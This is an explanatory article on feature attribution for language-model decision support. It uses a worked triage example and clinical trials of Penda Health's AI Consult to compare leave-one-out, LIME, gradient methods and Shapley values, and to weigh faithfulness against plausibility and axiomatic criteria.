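# Feature attribution for language-model decision support: what makes an explanation good for the person who decides

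## What a feature attribution is, and what a decision maker wants from it

A feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by splitting the input into parts, called features, and scoring how much each part contributed to that output. The technique is older than today's large language models (LLMs), but people now use it on them too, particularly in decision support, where a model reads a patient note, a loan file or a report and recommends something, and a person accepts or rejects the recommendation. The scores should help that person decide, but researchers disagree about what the scores must accurately reflect to do so.

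### A recommendation and the person who has to judge it

Penda Health, a private company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried such a system in 16 of them. Most of the staff are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. As an officer fills in the record of a visit, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks the entries and returns written guidance with a signal that is green for no issues, yellow for minor ones and red for critical concerns. The officer may accept the guidance, change it or ignore it. A survey, *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), uses the term decision support only for this arrangement, in which the model gives advice on a particular patient but "a clinician must review and decide".

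Reviewing the model's advice is hard. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of the tool, AI Consult, with 103 officers and 9,691 patients. The trial found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days. A panel of family physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated the advice in 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel thought the officer's choice clinically justified in only 284. With an earlier version of the tool, officers sometimes accepted harmful advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 records, in which the model gave harmful advice 115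 times. In 67 of those cases, some or all of the advice appeared in the officer's final notes. An explanation that only made officers more willing to follow the model would have helped when the advice was sound, but it would have done damage when the advice was harmful.

People other than the officer also need explanations, for different purposes. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, write that developers want to improve or debug the model, decision makers want to trust it to the right degree and decide well, and the people affected by a decision want to contest it or find a way to a better outcome. At Penda, the developer is whoever maintains the prompt and the alert thresholds, and needs to know what kinds of note the model misreads. For example, the earlier version once took "FGC", an officer's shorthand for fair general condition, to mean female genital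 circumcision. The decision maker is the officer, who is treating one patient and has about 11 minutes, the median consultation length in the trial. The affected person is the patient, who never sees the screen.

Not everyone distinguishes between these people. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) put the employee who operates a system and the person whose case it decides into one community of "users", so an insurance clerk and the applicant for a policy would count as the same audience. But the clerk needs to know whether to rely on a recommendation, while the applicant needs to know whether to contest it. In *Information That Matters* (2024), people whom algorithmic decisions might affect asked their own questions. The paper discusses how relevant the intention behind a system is to them, which no score on a sentence could convey. The roles do overlap, though. In *Advancing Human-Centered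 AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, clinicians wanted to know why a system had flagged a patient as high risk before they decided whether and how to act, and they also needed to justify the decision to the patient. People also adopt one another's viewpoints as their work requires, as *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) notes from earlier interviews. An officer who reports a misread abbreviation, for example, is briefly doing a developer's job.

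### Features, the value function and the scores

Someone has to choose what counts as a feature in a text, such as a word, a sentence, a paragraph or a field on a form, and the choice limits what a reader can learn from the scores. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that advises against a restaurant for a customer who refuses raw meat. When the features are sentences, the two highest scores go to the sentences with the relevant facts, which also contain other information. When the user splits those sentences into phrases, the phrases establishing that steak tartare is the restaurant's only dish get high scores, and the tool's measure of how well the scores track the model rises from 0.77 to 0.96. Smaller features take more computation because there are more of them to test.

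A triage note with three sentences will serve as an example. Sentence A reports chest pain at rest, sentence B reports an abnormal ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), and sentence C notes that the patient wears glasses. The model reads the note and may recommend "refer urgently". The setting is realistic, since *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* tested an LLM on real emergency triage notes and proposed it as a second reader working in the background. The numbers below are invented.

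| Sentences the model sees | Probability of "refer urgently" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 |
| A | 0.8 |
| A and C | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 |
| B and C | 0.8 |
| A and B | 0.9 |
| A, B and C | 0.9 |

Chest pain alone is nearly enough for a referral, and so is the ECG. The glasses make no difference in any row.

The value function is the rule that assigns a number to each row. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) writes it as a function *v* that takes a set of features and returns the model's output when only those features are present, so here *v*({A, B}) = 0.9 and *v*(∅) = 0.1. An attribution for the full note is a list of scores, one per feature. Most methods aim for scores that add up to the difference between the model's output on the full input and its output at some reference point. If the reference point is the empty note, that difference is 0.8. None of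 it should go to C. How to divide it between A and B is less obvious than it looks, because each produces most of the increase when the other is absent but adds very little when the other is present.

Filling in that table for a real LLM takes two decisions that readers of the scores are rarely told about. One is how to get a number from a model that writes text, and may write something different each time. Boyle and colleagues send each shortened text ten times and count how often the reply contains the target answer. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) measure how similar the reply to a shortened prompt is to the reply to the full one, and use that similarity as the value. Both methods give inexact values. For example, with ten replies, an estimate of a true probability of 0.8 has a standard deviation of about 0.13, which is more than the gap between 0.8 and 0.9 in the table.

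The other decision is what it means for a feature to be absent. Deleting sentence B gives the model a note that doesn't mention an ECG. Replacing it with "ECG normal" describes a healthier patient, for whom the probability might well be lower than 0.8. Averaging over the ECG results expected in someone with chest pain at rest, many of which would be abnormal, would give a third number. Naudot and colleagues point out that even the empty row needs measuring, since an LLM will respond to an empty prompt. Each choice gives a legitimate value function and the scores change with it, so, as Sarpong and Commey write, "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method."

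### How the methods get their scores

Removal methods take away parts of the input and measure how the output changes. The simplest, leave-one-out, removes each feature in turn from the full note. A scores 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, B also scores 0.1, and C scores 0. That leaves most of the 0.8 unaccounted for, because leave-one-out never tests a note missing both A and B. Shapley values use every row of the table, averaging a feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. Three sentences make 8 subsets, but twenty make more than a million, so in practice people sample. Removal methods require only the ability to send the model text and read the reply.

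Surrogate methods replace the model, near one input, with a simpler model that a person can read. The best known is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which also uses only the model's inputs and outputs. For text, it makes many copies of the note with pieces missing, records the model's output on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The formula's coefficients become the scores. With equal weight on each of the eight rows above, the fitted formula is 0.25 + 0.4 for A + 0.4 for B, with nothing for C. It is off by 0.15 in every row, and for the full note it predicts a probability of 1.05. If the fit puts nearly all its weight on notes with at most one sentence missing, the scores for A and B drop towards 0.1. The scores therefore depend heavily on how strongly the fit favours copies close to the original.

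Gradient methods require access to the model's internals. An LLM turns words into lists of numbers and computes its output from them. A gradient method calculates how fast the output would change if those numbers changed slightly, and a larger rate means a larger score. This takes little computation, but the rate can be close to zero where the output has levelled off, even for a feature that did much to bring it there. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) partly addresses this problem by using the model's raw output, before its conversion into a probability, so that confident predictions don't flatten the gradient. Its method also scores concepts found in the model's internal activity, and treats each score as an estimate of the effect of removing the concept. Penda reaches GPT-4o through OpenAI's servers and has no access to the internal values these methods need. Anyone in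 that position has to rely on removal or a surrogate.

### Three reasons to highlight the same sentence

Suppose the officer's screen highlights sentence B, the abnormal ECG. The highlight is an attribution if the sentence is marked because removing it would change the model's output. It is an evidence highlight if the sentence is marked because an abnormal ECG is a good reason for an urgent referral, and it would be just as correct if the ECG had no effect on the output. It shows a stated reason if the model was prompted for an explanation, its answer mentioned the abnormal ECG, and the software marked the matching sentence. These are easy to confuse because they can all mark the same words. But if the model had learned to refer patients who wear glasses, an accurate attribution would mark sentence C, while an evidence highlight would not. The stated reasons might or might not include the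 glasses.

Evidence can be very useful without being an attribution. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes a telephone triage system in which an LLM answers the yes-or-no questions of a nurses' guideline, and a fixed rule turns the most urgent "yes" into the recommendation. On 566 synthetic cases, the system chose the right level of care 95% of the time, compared with 47% for the same model without the guideline. A nurse can see which question determined the recommendation and check the answer against the note, but she can't see which words in the note led the model to answer yes.

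Stated reasons are harder to classify, because they can take the form of an attribution. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), LLMs judged whether two records describe the same thing and wrote a score for each attribute of the records. When researchers probed how the scores came about, a model's output described ranking the attributes by domain knowledge of how well such attributes tell records apart in general. It did not describe measuring what had moved the model's own answer, though this description is itself a stated reason and deserves the same caution. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) also found a gap between what an LLM writes and how it behaves. Given clinical data and the feature attributions of another, more conventional model, the LLM repeated the attributions but predicted much as before. The overlap between the features that the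 two models treated as important rose from 0.145 to 0.658, on a scale that ends at 1, while the LLM's accuracy rose by 3 percentage points.

### What the officer would like to know

A decision maker most needs to know whether to accept the model's output, and an attribution helps with that only indirectly. A high score on the glasses would be a good reason for suspicion. High scores on the chest pain and the ECG are somewhat reassuring, but a model can use the right sentences and still reach the wrong conclusion, and the officer needs her own medical knowledge to notice.

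"What did it miss?" can refer to several kinds of omission. If the model ignored a sentence the officer considers important, that sentence will have a low score. If nobody wrote down the patient's medication, there is no sentence to score. The scores also don't cover what is missing from the advice, and 37 of the harmful responses from the earlier AI Consult left out a critical diagnosis. Officers may also want help with their own omissions. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinician named Njeri says the tool helped her catch a child's condition she would otherwise have missed, and for that purpose it hardly matters which words prompted the model.

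A decision maker may also ask what would change the prediction. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) matches types of explanation to the questions users ask, and lists scores for a single prediction under "why". For "what if" and "how to be that" (what would have to differ for another outcome), it points to other methods, which alter the input and show the result. In the triage table, no single deletion brings the probability below 0.8, but deleting both A and B lowers it to 0.1. A reader couldn't work out that combined effect from the leave-one-out scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.

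Asking the model directly may not settle the matter. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, imagine a clinic that uses a points system to decide which chest-pain patients to fast-track. A patient gets 1 point for an abnormal ECG, 1 for raised troponin (a blood marker of heart damage) and half a point for being over 65, loses 1 for a clear non-cardiac cause, and is fast-tracked at 2 or more. If a patient at 1.5 then has a raised troponin result, the score goes to 2.5 and everyone can see why the patient is fast-tracked. The clinic then brings in a chatbot. A physician asks it what would happen if only the troponin changed, and it replies that this depends on the overall picture. The reply is sensible enough, but she has no fixed rule to check it against.

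Researchers tend to define a good explanation in one of four ways. Some require faithfulness, which means the explanation must accurately reflect what produced the model's output, however strange that is. Others set axioms, which are formal conditions on how to divide credit among features, and accept only methods that provably meet them. A third group considers an explanation good if the person who receives it can understand it, and a fourth if people make better decisions with it than without it.

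## The view that an explanation must be faithful to the model

The usual case for faithfulness comes from natural language processing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that researchers had often treated as one. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans". Faithfulness is how accurately the interpretation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model".

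An explanation can have either quality without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a program that learns from explanations people have written and then writes similar ones for a model's decisions. Nothing in its training ties those explanations to the model. The opposite case would have arisen at Penda if the officer's screen had shown an accurate attribution when the model misread "FGC". A high score on those three letters would have been correct but would have looked like a fault in the software.

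### The danger of a convincing false account

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes to be the model's reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because she would see no reason to look further. With no explanation, she would at least know that she doesn't know why the model made its prediction, and she would probably ignore an absurd explanation.

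Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, deliberately built a case like this. They asked law students which facts about a defendant a bail model should use. The students most clearly favored excluding race and gender and including earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two. To explain it, they generated if-then rules that imitated its predictions but used jail terms and missed court dates instead of race and gender. The rules matched the model's predictions on 98.2% of new cases.

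Of the students who saw the model itself, 9.1% said they would trust it enough to deploy it. Of those who saw the rules, 88% said so, although the researchers had warned them that the explanation showed only correlations. Another group saw rules that imitated the model about equally well but included race and gender, and 10% of that group said they would trust it. The study split only 41 students across four conditions, so each percentage comes from about ten people. The gap is still very large, and the students' written reasons suggest that it was caused by whether race and gender appeared in what they saw.

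Some laws also require a true account of how a decision was made. In February 2025, in a case about a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" in an automated decision. In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender who refuses credit to give reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as quoted by Compliance Alliance, a compliance service for banks. These rules protect the applicant, but they also matter to the loan officer who makes the decision. If she relied on a model's recommendation and has only a plausible explanation of it, she has no true reasons to give the applicant.

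### Agreement with human annotators

A common way to grade an attribution is to ask people to mark the words that justify the right answer, then check whether the attribution gives those words high scores. Jacovi and Goldberg reject this as a test of faithfulness. They argue that people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model that well wouldn't need the explanation, and that human judgements therefore measure plausibility.

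In the triage example, a nurse would mark the chest pain and the ECG without having seen the model, and she would mark the same sentences if a different model had made the recommendation. The model had no influence on her marks, so they can't carry information about it. Similarly, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) repeats the point from earlier work that an automatic method explains nothing about a model if its explanations stay the same when researchers replace the model's learned weights with random ones.

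The problem is worst when the model is wrong, because annotators explain the correct answer and the decision maker needs an explanation of the answer she got. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) asked for the words behind the true answer when comparing models with annotators, and for the words behind the model's own answer when testing faithfulness. One of their items pairs a sentence about five children playing soccer with the claim that ten children are playing. The annotators marked "five" and "ten", which show the contradiction. If a model wrongly decided that the first sentence supports the second because both mention children playing, an accurate attribution would mark "children" and "playing" and score poorly against the annotators' words.

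DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) built *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with human markings. It measures both how closely an explanation matches those markings and how much the words it selects influence the model. For one model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, they compared LIME with attention weights, the numbers inside the model that govern how much it draws on each word.

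| How the words were ranked | Agreement with annotators | Average fall in the model's confidence when top-ranked words are removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| At random | 0.259 | 0.058 |

LIME's agreement with the annotators was little better than chance, yet the words it picked had the most influence on the model. On two other datasets, LIME did best on both measures. Even so, good agreement with annotators doesn't establish that the words a method picks influence the model.

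The mismatch can be stranger with LLMs. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) had open models look for signs of forced labour in news articles, and applied two gradient-based attribution methods. The highest scores often went to a marker that the software puts at the start of every text, and others to names like "Reuters" and "CNN". They still hold that a good explanation should reflect the model's strategy even when people find it unintuitive.

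But an attribution isn't faithful just because it is odd. When Brandl and Eberle masked words in order of importance, the attributions' top words generally affected the answer less than the annotators' words did. The comparison somewhat favoured the annotators, since the researchers had sorted the annotators' words by measured effect on the model. Even so, the researchers needed an experiment on the model to find out that those words affected its answers.

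### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures for experiments of this kind. Both start with a selection of features *S*, such as the highest-scoring sentences, and compare the output on the full input with the output on a shortened one. If *N* is the set of all the features and *v* is the value function, then

comprehensiveness(*S*) = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *S*)

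sufficiency(*S*) = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*S*)

High comprehensiveness means the model becomes much less confident without the selection. For sufficiency, lower is better, despite the name: a value near zero means the model is about as confident with the selection alone as with everything. The triage example gives these values:

| Selected sentences | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (chest pain, ECG) | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
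| A (chest pain) | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
| C (glasses) | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| A, B and C | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |

Selecting A and B gives the best possible result for this note. Removing them lowers the model's output to 0.1, the same as for an empty note, and keeping only them preserves the full 0.9.

The values for A alone are harder to interpret. A comprehensiveness of 0.1 suggests that the chest pain hardly matters, while a sufficiency of 0.1 suggests that it is nearly all the model needs. Both are correct, because the ECG is enough to keep the probability at 0.8 when the chest pain is removed from the input. If the officer sees only sentence A highlighted and then learns that the pain was indigestion, she might conclude that the recommendation no longer stands. The model would still recommend a referral because of the ECG. The low comprehensiveness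 is a sign that the highlight leaves something out.

Selecting the whole note scores as well as selecting A and B, so neither measure penalises an explanation for including too much. DeYoung and colleagues therefore fix the explanation's length. In one version they select as many words as annotators marked on average in that dataset, and in another they average the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words. They also report scores for words ranked at random, since removing half of a text usually affects the output whichever half it is.

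Explanations that score well on measures of faithfulness may agree less with human annotations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) compared highlights of single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases. Pairs of phrases did best on most criteria, but showed a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with human annotations.

### Degrees of faithfulness

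Both measures give a number rather than a yes-or-no answer, which is consistent with Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation is much simpler than the computation it describes, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. Researchers repeatedly found such inputs and concluded that the method was unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail that test, so the test can't help anyone choose between methods. They prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input. For instance, an attribution method might be reliable on three-sentence triage notes and poor on a ten-page history.

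It is still unclear what a degree of faithfulness would measure. Jacovi and Goldberg found no standard definition of a model's "reasoning process", only assumptions that researchers rely on without always stating them. One is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The bail study casts doubt on this, because its rules nearly always matched the model's predictions while using different facts. Another assumption is that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest. This is false of the triage model, in which the ECG adds 0.7 without the chest pain and 0.1 with it.

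More recent accounts avoid the problem by defining faithfulness by what an explanation lets someone predict. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. The test compares how well the observer predicts the model's answer to an altered question with and without the explanation.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Guide Labs, give a more formal definition. They call an attribution faithful only with respect to a specified set of interventions, which are changes to the input or to the model's internal values, and a specified tolerance. It has to meet two conditions:

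- **Agreement:** the scores predict the effect of each intervention to within the tolerance. If the output really changes by Δ and the scores imply a change of Δ̂, then |Δ − Δ̂| must be no larger than the tolerance ξ.
- **Validity:** the interventions produce inputs or internal states of a kind that the model's training covered.

Whether scores are faithful depends on the set of interventions, as the triage note shows. The leave-one-out scores are 0.1, 0.1 and 0. If the only interventions are deletions of a single sentence, these scores predict every effect exactly, so they are faithful even with a tolerance of zero. If deletions of several sentences are also allowed, and the predicted effect is the sum of the scores, they predict a fall of 0.2 for deleting A and B together, but the real fall is 0.8. Scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0 predict that deletion correctly, but they predict a fall of 0.4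 for deleting A alone, when the real fall is 0.1. The smallest possible maximum error is 0.2, which scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0 achieve. With a tolerance of 0.1, therefore, no list of scores for this note is faithful to all the deletions.

Validity concerns whether the experiment is fair. A model has probably seen many documents like a triage note without an ECG, but a note with every second word blanked out is unusual, and the model's response to it may show only how it handles strange text. Madsen and colleagues argue that standard removal methods often fail on validity for this reason. They argue that gradient methods can fail on agreement, because the effect of a tiny change may not predict the effect of removing a whole word. They have a stake in this argument because Guide Labs trained its own model, Steerling-8B, on masked text so that masking would be a valid intervention. Penda couldn't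 check validity for GPT-4o because OpenAI doesn't publish the training data.

### What "faithful" leaves open

Calling an attribution faithful therefore means little unless one also names the interventions and the tolerance. The rules in the bail study were faithful in that they predicted the model's output for nearly all defendants in the test data. They could do this without using race or gender because other facts in a defendant's record correlate with both. But if only a defendant's race were changed, the model's prediction might change and the rules' prediction could not. When Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other participants explore explanations of the model interactively, for example by asking how it treated different races, only one trusted the model.

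The validity condition would sometimes rule out the intervention that could show an explanation is wrong. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can match a model perfectly while using the wrong feature. In their proof, two features always have the same value, and the model uses one while the explanation uses the other. Only an input in which the features differ could reveal the mismatch, and the model has never received such an input. Under the definition from Madsen and colleagues, testing with that input would be invalid, so an explanation based on either feature could count as faithful. The person relying on the model might care a great deal which explanation is true, particularly if the features differ after deployment.

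The right interventions depend on what the decision maker wants to know. An officer who doubts the ECG reading wants to know what the model would recommend if the ECG were normal, and she can't learn that from scores that are faithful only to deletions. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting choices such as which interventions were used alongside the scores.

The right tolerance depends on the decision too. If the clinic's software shows a red alert at probabilities above 0.85, deleting the sentence about chest pain lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.8 and turns the alert off. An error of 0.1 in the scores could then hide that the alert depended on that sentence. If the threshold were 0.5, the same error would do no harm here. In practice, ten replies per shortened note are too few to verify a tolerance of 0.1.

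### A faithful account that nobody can use

The main objection to this view is that an explanation can be faithful and still be useless to the person who receives it. A complete list of a model's weights and calculations would be faithful, but an officer with 11 minutes per patient could not use it. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, the European court held that merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently intelligible explanation. Short explanations can also fail to show what a reader might well want to know. Sun found that highlights with high faithfulness scores were not always good indicators of whether a model had used the documents supplied to it.

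An unfaithful explanation can be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, even though the highlights would not show what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that better decisions are not evidence of faithfulness. Someone who cares only about decisions could reply that faithfulness therefore doesn't matter.

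Defenders of faithfulness answer that this kind of usefulness is fragile. The imaginary system works only because it detects the model's errors. A real one would have to learn to do that from past errors, and it would still produce reassuring highlights when the model made a new kind of error. Suppose a model has learned to refer patients who wear glasses, and the screen always highlights the most medically relevant sentence. As long as most patients with glasses are also older and sicker, the highlights will seem to explain the referrals well. But when the model refers a healthy young man with glasses and a mild cough, the screen will highlight the cough, and the officer will have no way to see that the glasses led to the referral. An accurate attribution would highlight the glasses, which would give her a chance to notice the error, though she might still miss it.

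Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, agree that a faithful explanation may be too technical or too far from the user's task to support a decision, but they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. They see usefulness as a further requirement that can't replace faithfulness.

The reply is strong against anything presented as showing what the model did. It is weaker against information that isn't presented that way, such as an evidence highlight. Highlighting the ECG sentence won't reveal that the model relies on glasses, but if the officer understands what the highlight means, it gives her no reason to think she has checked the model.

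## The view that attributions must satisfy axioms

No list of three scores predicts the effect of every deletion from the triage note, because the chest pain and the abnormal ECG are each nearly enough for a referral on their own. Any list has to divide the credit for this overlap somehow. More experiments on the model won't show how to divide it, since the table already contains the probability for every combination of sentences. Supporters of the axiomatic view choose in advance the conditions that a fair division should meet, and accept only methods that provably meet them.

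The best-known conditions come from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how players should share what they earn together when some combinations of players earn more than others. In an attribution, the features are the players and the model's output is what they earn.

### Four axioms and the scores they allow

Let *N* be the set of all *n* features, *v* the value function and φ(*i*) the score of feature *i*. *S* ∪ {*i*} means a set of features *S* with *i* added. Researchers now usually state Shapley's axioms like this:

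- Efficiency (or completeness): the scores add up to the difference between the output on the full input and the output with no features. In symbols, the sum of all φ(*i*) equals *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅).
- Symmetry: two features with the same effect in every context get the same score. If *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) = *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) for every *S* that contains neither, then φ(*i*) = φ(*j*).
- Null player: a feature that never changes the output gets zero. If *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) = *v*(*S*) for every *S* without *i*, then φ(*i*) = 0.
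- Linearity: the scores for a sum of two value functions, *v* + *w*, are the scores for *v* plus the scores for *w*. Multiplying a value function by a constant multiplies its scores by the same constant.

Shapley proved that only one way of scoring meets all four:

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The right-hand bracket is what *i* adds to *S*. The left-hand bracket is the probability that exactly the members of *S* come before *i* when the features are put in random order.

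The triage note has three sentences, which can be added in six orders. The chest pain sentence adds 0.7 in the three orders where it comes before the ECG sentence and 0.1 in the three where it comes after, so its average is 0.4. By the same reasoning, the ECG sentence also gets 0.4. The glasses sentence gets 0, so the scores add up to the full rise of 0.8.

Sarpong and Commey outline why the axioms allow only one attribution. Any value function is a sum of pieces, each of which contributes only when every feature in some group is present. The triage model's rise above 0.1 has three such pieces: 0.7 if the chest pain is present, 0.7 if the ECG is present, and −0.6 if both are. Features outside a group get no share of its piece, by the null-player axiom. Features in the group share it equally, by symmetry and efficiency. Each feature's shares add up across pieces, by linearity. The chest pain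 therefore gets 0.7 from its own piece and −0.3 from the joint piece, for a total of 0.4.

The −0.6 is the overlap between the two sentences, and it explains why the Shapley values differ from the leave-one-out scores. Shapley's formula subtracts half of the overlap from each of the two sentences' scores. Leave-one-out subtracts all of it from both, giving 0.1, 0.1 and 0, so 0.6 of the 0.8 rise goes uncredited. An officer who read those scores as shares of the credit would conclude that nothing in the note mattered much.

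*Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) gives one of the better reasons to care whether scores satisfy axioms. Nobody knows the right scores for a complicated text, but in some simple cases the right answer is clear. Proof that a method gets those cases right is a reason to trust it more in the others. Chen and Guo add a condition of their own, that a phrase's score must not be negative if the phrase never lowers the output compared with some reference wording. They prove that Shapley values meet this condition when the value function replaces each absent phrase with its reference wording.

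Their example uses FinBERT, a language model that rates the tone of financial text from −1 to 1. FinBERT rates "The company reported strong earnings for this quarter" at about 0.94. It rates the reference sentence, which mentions a financial statement for this year and omits "strong", at about −0.04. The Shapley values are 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter". They add up to 0.98, the difference between the two ratings.

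Chen and Guo also use linearity. An officer may want to know why the model ranks an urgent referral above a routine appointment. By linearity, a sentence's score for that comparison is its score for the urgent referral minus its score for the routine appointment. If the ECG sentence scored 0.4 for the referral and −0.3 for the appointment, it would score 0.7 for the comparison, and the software could compute this without calling the model again.

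### When the model's answers vary

Shapley's theorem assumes that *v*(*S*) is one fixed number, but an LLM may reply differently to the same prompt. Naudot and colleagues designed llmSHAP for decision support with LLMs, and worked out which axioms still hold when replies vary. They consider efficiency, symmetry and null player, and leave out linearity because they never combine value functions.

Efficiency is the axiom that randomness breaks. With only the chest pain (A) and the ECG (B) in the note, the formula becomes:

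φ(A) = ½ [*v*(A) − *v*(∅)] + ½ [*v*(A, B) − *v*(B)]

φ(B) = ½ [*v*(B) − *v*(∅)] + ½ [*v*(A, B) − *v*(A)]

When the two lines are added, *v*(A) and *v*(B) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave *v*(A, B) − *v*(∅). But suppose the software queries the model again each time it needs a value, and gets 0.8 for *v*(A) in the top line and 0.7 in the bottom one. If every other value is exact, A scores 0.4 and B scores 0.45, for a total of 0.85 instead of 0.8. Averaging several replies reduces the mismatch but may not eliminate it.

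llmSHAP addresses this by storing the first value for each subset and reusing it, so that every subset has one value and Shapley's theorem applies. Naudot and colleagues warn that this may make the model look less random than it is. The axioms also now hold for the stored values, which can be wrong. Suppose the model recommends referral in eight of ten replies to the chest pain alone and in seven of ten replies to the chest pain and glasses. If the other values are exact, the glasses get a score of about −0.02, although they have no effect on the model's probability. The null-player axiom doesn't prevent this because it applies only when the measured values with and without the glasses are exactly equal.

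Storing replies also saves many calls, but the number of subsets still doubles with each added feature. A variant that needs fewer calls slides a window along the text and computes Shapley values for a few neighbouring features at a time, keeping everything outside the window in the prompt. It then averages each feature's scores over the windows that contain it. This method is the same as leave-one-out when the window holds one feature, and gives the full Shapley value when the window covers the whole text. The table combines the results of Naudot and colleagues on the axioms with the number of calls for ten features, at one reply per call.

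| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, new reply each time | no | yes | yes | about 10,240 |
| Shapley, stored replies | yes | yes | yes | 1,024 |
| Sliding window of three | no | no | yes | 64 |
| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes | 11 |

If calls ran one at a time and each took one second, 1,024 calls would take 17 minutes, longer than the median consultation at Penda. Leave-one-out would take 11 seconds. Running the calls in parallel would shorten the wait without reducing the cost. Collecting ten replies per subset would multiply every figure by ten.

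The sliding window's loss of symmetry is a serious problem because it makes scores depend on where the officer happens to mention each detail. Take the triage note with a window of two, and assume the order of the sentences makes no difference to the model. If the officer mentions the chest pain, then the ECG, then the glasses, the scores are 0.4, 0.25 and 0. The ECG scores lower than the chest pain only because it is in the middle and falls into two windows. If the glasses come between the other two sentences, the chest pain and the ECG never share a window, and each scores 0.1.

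Naudot and colleagues prove the failure with an abstract example. It has four features, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The output is 1 for {*a*, *b*} and for {*b*, *c*}, 2 for all four together, and 0 for everything else. Here *a* and *c* are interchangeable, so symmetry requires equal scores, and the scores should total 2. With a window of two, the algorithm works like this:

- Window {*a*, *b*}: *c* and *d* stay in. The output rises from 0 to 2 only when both *a* and *b* are present, so each gets 1.
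- Window {*b*, *c*}: *a* and *d* stay in, and *b* and *c* get 1 each in the same way.
- Window {*c*, *d*}: *a* and *b* stay in, so the output starts at 1. It falls to 0 with only one of *c* and *d* added and reaches 2 with both. Each gets ½(−1) + ½(2) = 0.5.

The averages over the windows are 1 for *a*, 1 for *b*, 0.75 for *c* and 0.5 for *d*. Both axioms fail, because the averages total 3.25 and *a* and *c* differ. Both also fail for the scores in the first version of the paper (0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0), which are the scores if the features outside each window are absent.

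The software can also save calls by sampling some orders of the features at random instead of trying them all. For a note with twenty sentences, 100 random orders need about 2,000 calls, while trying every subset takes more than a million. If the software stores the replies, the scores from each order still add up exactly, but symmetry holds only approximately. If the chest pain came before the ECG in six of ten sampled orders, it would score 0.46 and the ECG 0.34, even though the model treats them identically. With 100 orders, the typical error is about 0.03.

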